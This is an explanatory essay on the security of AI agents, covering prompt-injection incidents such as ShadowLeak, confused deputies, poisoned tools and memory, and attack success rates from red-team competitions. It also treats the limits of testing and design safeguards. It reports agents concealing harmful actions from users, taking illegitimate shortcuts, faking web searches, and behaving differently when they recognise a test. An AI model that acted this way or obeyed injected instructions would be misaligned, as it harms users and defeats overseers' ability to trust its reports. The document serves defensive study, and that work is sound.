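ShadowLeak was a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included the messages' contents. The agent visited the address from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded the visit. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

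Blocking one route for data theft can leave others open. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three new zero-click methods against Copilot in December 2026, about a year and a half after the EchoLeak fix. The three conditions also apply only to data theft. An agent that reads a hostile web page and can make payments may lose its user's money without seeing any private data.

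### Confused deputies, misleading tools and poisoned memory

Security specialists call a trusted component a "confused deputy" when someone with less access tricks it into using its greater access for them. The stranger who wrote to the accountancy practice could not open the shared folder, but the assistant could. In ordinary software, developers can fix this by making the component check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably. He suggests judging the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also favours lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

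An attacker can trick an agent into misusing its permissions without hiding instructions in the text it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

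In another of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

A tool can mislead an agent even before the agent uses it, because agents choose tools by reading descriptions, often written by the tools' suppliers. The agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can publish a malicious tool with an attractive description and a name close to that of a legitimate tool. A careless supplier's vague description may also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. A tool's output also goes into the prompt, so a tool that should only supply exchange rates could return instructions about something else.

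Some agents keep notes between sessions, so hostile text saved in one session can take effect in a later one. Suppose an invoice sent to the accountancy practice contains an instruction to remember a supplier's new bank account. The assistant saves this as a note. Three weeks later, an employee asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to the account in the note. The employee's request was legitimate, and the only outside text in that session came from the assistant's own memory. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, including through poisoned memory.

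Memory can also defeat the safeguard of keeping risky conditions in separate sessions. An operator might prevent an assistant from reading outside content, such as mail, and sending anything in the same session. Each kind of session would pass a test, but a note saved while reading outside content could still influence what the assistant does in a later session where it can send. Like a backdoor, a poisoned note may have no effect until the right conditions arise. The operator can delete it more easily than a backdoor because it is in storage rather than in the model's weights, but someone has to find it first.

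### How often attacks succeed

The largest early measurement of how often people can get agents to break their own rules came from a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. The agents used simulated tools in 44 simulated settings, such as healthcare, finance and customer support. In one setting, an attacker persuaded an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

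Attacks hidden in material that the agents read worked much better than attacks typed directly into the chat:

| What the attacker achieved | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Zou and colleagues calculated success rates per user session, which can include several messages, and this is probably why the rates are higher than 3.4%. Participants also chose their own targets and methods, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the gap is wide, and it is widest for prohibited actions, where a successful attack does more than produce bad text.

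The team then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most of the models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve to match.

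The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed used only indirect attacks and usually set a harder goal, which was to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then conceal it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks and rules differed from those in 2025, so the similarity between the overall rate and the 3.4% from that year is not evidence of a lack of progress.

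Attackers in this competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world. That seems right for a casual attacker, but one who can study a particular product for months and adapt to its responses might do better than the participants. Even at a success rate of 0.5%, a thousand attacks of similar quality would produce about five successes.

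In developers' own tests, how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the number of attempts and the setting. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the report Anthropic released with that model in February 2026.

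| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63% suggests that some targets were much harder than others. The results for Opus 4.6 are more striking for an operator, because the model resisted every attack in a coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it worked through a graphical interface. A single score for the model would have hidden this difference.

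Newer models seem to resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since participants had developed their attacks against other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's model has improved too.

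The improvement has been uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% for direct attacks generated by another OpenAI model, and 3.77% for indirect ones. The two sets of attacks differed in difficulty, so the ratio between the rates means little. Direct attacks now look close to solved in OpenAI's tests, but indirect attacks through email, web pages and tools, which matter most for agents, still succeed often enough that operators should plan for them.

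### When agents rely on other agents

Many systems divide work between several agents, with one planning, another searching for information and a third carrying out the plan. Each passes text to the next, and every handover again lacks a boundary between instructions and data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the trusted agent can affect both. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, like a computer worm.

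A failure of this kind can start without an attacker. In one scenario from the agencies' guidance, a small flaw in coordination makes planning, search and execution agents repeatedly revise the plan and hand vague tasks to each other. The extra traffic strains the system and some tasks fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented results, which later agents accept as true. One agent then selects a bad tool, the tool returns harmful instructions, and the system exposes sensitive data.

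The scenario is an illustration and gives no failure rate, but simple arithmetic shows why long chains are fragile. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody catches them, the whole chain gives the right result only about 77% of the time. A real system could do better if later agents notice mistakes, or worse if one mistake makes others more likely.

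A later agent may miss an attack on an earlier one because it often sees only a summary of the earlier agent's work. Results from the 2026 competition suggest how often such a summary could mislead. When an attack got the model to carry out the harmful action, the final reply also met the judges' standard for concealment about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The competition tested replies meant for human users, but an agent that reads only the same reply has no more information than a person would.

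Having a second agent check the first works only if the checker does not fail on the same inputs. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often transferred between models, and warned of correlated failures across different AI systems. In the 2026 competition, one attack template worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, so buying the checker from a different company offers limited protection against a strong attack.

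None of the tested attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A robust model used as a checker might therefore catch many of the attacks that get past a weaker agent. But nobody designed those attacks to fool both models, and an attacker who knew about the checker would try to.

After a failure, investigators may struggle to work out which agent caused it. The agencies describe a group of agents that together approve a wrong payment. Each agent makes a small part of the decision, and the logs are scattered among them. Rerunning the task may not reveal the cause either, because agents can act differently when given the same prompt again.

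## What testing before release can and cannot show

Clean test results put a limit on how often a system can fail. The limit is looser than people tend to expect, and it applies only to uses that resemble the tests.

### How much a clean result rules out

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a tester who runs 100 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

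If a system fails each of n independent tests with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time. When all n tests pass, statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

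After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. For a system with 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

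The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every failure. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may reveal little more than the ten questions would. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Why more tests do not close a gap in context

A system's failure rate usually differs from one context to another. The overall rate in use is a weighted sum:

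failure rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each w is a context's share of all use, and each p is the failure rate in that context. Tests give information about a p only if they include its context.

Suppose that 2% of the accountancy assistant's tasks will involve handling outside mail while it can send replies unchecked, and that the tests include no such tasks. If the assistant passes all 10,000 tests on its other tasks, its failure rate on those tasks is at most 0.03%. Its failure rate on the untested 2% could still be as high as 100%, so the bound on the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.03% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.03%. Passing a million tests of the same kind would lower that bound only to 2.00%.

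Assuming a 100% failure rate in an untested context is usually far too pessimistic. But any lower figure has to come from something other than the tests, such as an argument that the untested context works like the tested ones. That argument can be wrong even when the contexts look similar. The fine-tuned model that Dubiński and colleagues studied gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned a fishing trip.

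A model used in hospitals before chatbots became widespread shows how large the gap can be. Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, sold a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

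In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 hospital stays, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic had plenty of data, so a lack of testing is unlikely to explain the result. The company objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. If so, Epic's own figures could not be used to predict how the model would perform in a hospital that had not yet tuned it.

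The same concern applies to newer systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), notes that most evaluations before release take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a review of more than 300 references by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists tests that poorly reflect the risks of deployment as one of three main challenges in AI governance.

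### Testing combinations of settings

An integrator can list some contexts in advance because they correspond to settings in the product, but there can be too many combinations to test. Twenty on/off settings give 2^20, or 1,048,576, configurations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings. Twenty settings form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, and one on with the other off, either way round). That makes 760 cases, but a single test covers 190 of them at once, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. With only three settings, four tests are enough:

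| Test | Reads outside mail | Searches shared folder | Sends without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns of this table contain all four states. But no test has all three settings on, the configuration that leaked the tax file. Pairwise coverage finds failures that depend on one or two settings but may miss those that depend on three or more. A failure that needs five particular settings would occur in 32,768 of the million configurations, and a set of eight tests could easily include none of them.

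Testers also have to know which settings matter. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email failed because her inbox was large, and nobody would have listed that as an on/off setting. Single-session tests would miss a poisoned note in an agent's memory, however many settings they covered.

Because models' outputs are partly random, a configuration that can fail may still pass a test by luck. If it fails in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 29 runs per configuration, or 232 runs for eight configurations. Detecting a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes about 2,400 runs for all eight.

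### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

When a test finds no failures, testers can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. A prompt that the model refuses in one test might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary sampling is a slow way to detect this, since 500 attempts would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a model will give a harmful answer to a given prompt. They use importance sampling. They draw the samples from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then weight each answer by how likely the model under test would have been to write it.

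A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

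Jones and colleagues first measure the elicitation probability, p, of each prompt in a test set of perhaps 1,000. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

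In a made-up example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, even though no prompt in the test came close to either figure.

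The team checked the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 72% were across a wider range of settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

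Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that people will use the system with the same kinds of prompts as in the test, only more of them, so they address scale but not contexts missing from the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. The largest deployments the researchers simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast for billions of prompts would rely on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked.

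*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. The method finds the most severe 10% of results, for instance, generates more prompts like the ones that caused them, and then finds the most severe 10% of the new results. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but each stage only has to estimate a probability of 1 in 10. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to measure how often models produced extremely long answers.

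These probabilities hold only for the prompts the method generates, which it assembles mathematically from fragments of text. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and caution against reading them as rates in real use. The estimates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Ordinary red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so it can find severe failures but cannot show how common they are.

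### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a test of this kind. The researchers took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, OpenAI ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

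The replays correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused misbehaviour in the past, got only seven right, about as many as guessing would. A model's improvement on a fixed set of hard prompts is therefore weak evidence that its users will see fewer failures.

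Forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, rather than to changes in what users asked.

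Replays also miss some contexts. The main study excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, so its results provide little evidence about an integrator's email assistant. Agents are also harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, the team used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a model trying to tell the real session from the imitation did no better than chance.

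Replaying earlier conversations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. An integrator launching a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to replay, so it may have to treat a limited release as a further test.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with realistic tasks can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In the weighted sum above, "being tested" is then a separate context, with its own failure rate and almost no share of real use. Ten thousand tests without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate in that context, but not on the failure rate in ordinary use.

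Current models are good at telling traditional tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the test, and 5.38% of records from real use. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, which is a strong argument for using them to test models.

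In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records drawn from both. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. This ability is difficult to measure, because the scores also depended on which questions the models were asked and which model had written the real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations.

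These results measure whether a model can recognise a test, usually when somebody asks it directly. The evidence is mixed on whether models do so unprompted and change their behaviour. OpenAI's alignment team wrote in 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false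 one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

A small experiment with a newer model suggests otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

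Anthropic's measurements suggest that the issue is growing. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

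That complaint matters because testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness without knowing whether it raises or lowers scores. A good score would overstate a model's safety if Fable 5.2's behaviour in that environment were typical, while a poor score would understate it if the pattern in Hsu and Arnesen's six models were typical. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Developers can also run the same task with different cues about its purpose to see whether the result changes.

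### What tests do establish, and how to make them more informative

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If the accountancy assistant sends a client's file to a stranger once in testing, the practice knows that this configuration can leak files and can change it without first estimating how likely a leak is. Clean results can rule out common failures in the contexts tested, if the model behaves the same way outside the test. They can also show that a repair works on the inputs that used to cause failures.

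Testers can learn much more from the same number of tests if they choose the contexts well. In the earlier example, 10,000 clean tests that ignored 2% of the assistant's tasks left an overall bound of 2.03%. If the tester instead runs 5,000 tests on that 2% and 5,000 on the rest, and all of them pass, the bound is 0.06% for each group and overall. (Each group's bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is somewhat lower.) The tester has to think of the neglected context first, and checking the system's permissions is a better way to find it than running more tests.

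In scenario-based testing, testers choose a harm and build a situation that could cause it. The practice could copy its real configuration, including the shared folder and permission to send, and replace the client files with dummies. It would fill the inbox to a realistic size and then send the assistant two kinds of outside request, one written as if from a bookkeeper who has confused two clients and the other as if from a thief who words the message as an instruction. If 300 varied requests of each kind produced no leak, the failure rate for requests like those would be at most about 1%. This bound is modest, but the two tests in the original story provided none for this situation.

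Past incidents are a good source of test scenarios. After failures in a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and used those failures to build tests as long as real tasks. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such tests are most useful against failures similar to past ones, so they complement a search for new kinds of failure.

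Testing against deliberate attacks requires red teaming, because the rule of three does not hold when someone chooses the inputs. An attacker looks for the context with the highest failure rate and keeps returning to it, so an average over ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger. In the agent competitions described earlier, attacks succeeded far more often after repeated attempts, so a red team needs time to adapt and try again. Its successful attacks identify weaknesses to fix, but if it fails to break in, that shows only that people with those skills, that access and that much time did not find a way.

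Red teams also learn more from testing the whole system than from testing the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who see only the finished model miss risks that depend on the procedures and controls around it, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. But EchoLeak supports the argument, since attacking Copilot's model alone would not have revealed how the data got out.

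## Designing the integration: hazards, permissions and isolation

Testing cannot find every weakness, so integrators also try to design systems that limit the harm a weakness can do. Before launch, they decide what the system may read and change, and which of its actions need a person's approval.

### What six security agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance behind the procurement and patching scenarios above, also deals with how to design an integration. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies' premise is that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should therefore put resilience, reversibility and containing damage ahead of efficiency. They sort the risks into five categories:

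| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Somebody sets the system up insecurely | The system checks permissions once, at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
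| Structure | Links between agents and tools let a fault spread | One agent accepts another's invented result |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents together approve a wrong payment |

The agencies mainly recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. The version on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's site, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), kept the same restriction after a revision in September.

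This advice is hard to reconcile with the agencies' opening remark that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Many of their readers must already be running agents that the advice rules out, and for them the detailed controls matter more than the advice itself.

### When software moves physical equipment

A toxic release from a chemical plant cannot be undone the way a deleted office file often can. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint publication of nine agencies from seven countries, covers the use of AI with computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment works. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use makes sense, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

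The nine agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent facts. Even a correct answer may arrive too late to be useful. The agencies say operators typically use simpler predictive models near the machinery and language models in the business offices, potentially on data exported from the plant.

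The agencies prefer the plant to send data out to the AI system without giving that system a persistent connection back in. In their fictional example, a model with read-only access predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. An attacker who took over the model could mislead the maintenance staff but could not send the generator a command.

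Some AI systems control equipment directly. The agencies want a person involved in those cases, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They therefore also recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is a fallback only if staff still have the skills to operate the equipment, and the agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode those skills.

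### Finding the hazards in a procurement agent

The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding dangerous interactions before they happen. With traditional methods, analysts divide a system into components, work out how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents also happen when every component does what its designers intended.

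One of their examples involves a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the motion of the ferries triggered it. Neither the device nor the ferries had malfunctioned, but the cars could not drive off, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

The agencies' procurement scenario is a good illustration of STPA, though they do not apply the method to it themselves. In it, an organisation lets an agent read email, edit contracts and approve payments, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

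The analysis begins with losses, which here include losing money and running out of supplies. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is an approved payment in the payment system to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The organisation can control whether such an approval exists, but not how fast a thief would empty the account. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that approved payments must go only to the supplier's accounts.

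Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information each relies on. The finance director sets the agent's spending limits. The agent sends approvals to the payment system and changes to the contract store. It relies on tools for information about suppliers and deliveries, and the finance team relies on the audit log to see what the agent has done. Other agents also rely on the agent's approvals.

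The analyst then takes each control action and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen. For payments, they might give:

| Type | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The agent does not pay a supplier of essential parts | The system must alert staff before a payment becomes overdue |
| Taken when unsafe | The agent pays an account that has changed without confirmation | Someone must confirm new account details independently |
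| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The payment system must require a delivery record |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends | Payments must stop when the contract does |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each unsafe action could happen. The procurement agent might pay the wrong account because an attacker has altered the tool that looks up suppliers, or because the tool has confused two suppliers with similar names. Or another agent might request the payment and leave the procurement agent to check the account, while the procurement agent treats the account as already checked. The finance team may then miss the mistake because the log shows an approval from an agent they trust.

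A reviewer who checked each component separately could pass them all. The lookup tool only reads data, so it seems low-risk. The payment system correctly accepts requests from an authorised agent, and the log correctly names that agent. The weakness is emergent, because a high-stakes payment depends on a tool that nobody thought worth protecting. One remedy from the analysis is to confirm new account details through a source the tool cannot alter, such as a phone number already on file, which works equally well against fraud and record errors.

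STPA depends on the analyst's knowledge of the system. If nobody mentions that other agents rely on the procurement agent's approvals, the analysis will miss that route. STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and the number of scenarios grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios.

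Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found, and many more, at lower cost. But they are pioneers of the method and wrote before today's agents existed. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers have only recently started applying STPA to frontier AI.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) made an early attempt to turn the results of a hazard analysis into rules that software can enforce. They analysed a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, so a defence that looks only for hostile instructions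 would miss the leak.

Doshi and colleagues derived two rules. No email may contain information that is private to its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by one email to each attendee. A program then searched all sequences of steps up to a certain length in a formal model of the agent. It quickly found leaks when the rules were left out. With the rules in place it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The formal model was small, and the team had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

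### Permissions and isolation

The six agencies recommend controls that would interrupt the procurement attack at different points. First, each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. If the procurement agent shared an account with a clerk, the log could not show which of them had approved a payment. Separate identities would not have stopped the attack, though, because the fraudulent approvals came from the real agent.

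Least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs, would have reduced the damage. Few procurement tasks require an agent to read outside mail, rewrite contracts and also approve payments. The agencies suggest separate roles for reading and acting, and say that no agent should be able to change its own privileges. For example, one agent could read a supplier's invoice and prepare a payment, and a second could submit it without seeing the supplier's text. This helps only if the second agent checks the payment against a source other than the first agent.

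Permissions also go out of date. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using the permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions. The agencies want a central service to authorise each request as it arrives. For a payment, the service could check the amount, the recipient and who asked for it. Doshi and colleagues add that whatever enforces such rules must be independent of the agent, because the agent may not follow them.

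A credential is a key or token that an agent uses to prove its identity to a service. The agencies advise using credentials that expire when a job ends, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. If a payment token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it, but someone who controls the agent during those ten minutes still can.

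The agencies would also restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, with standard descriptions free of persuasive language. This keeps out malicious tools with familiar names. It helps less in the procurement scenario, where the attacker took over a tool the organisation already used. A fixed version number also would not reveal a change on the supplier's servers, so the agent should treat even the output of approved tools as untrusted.

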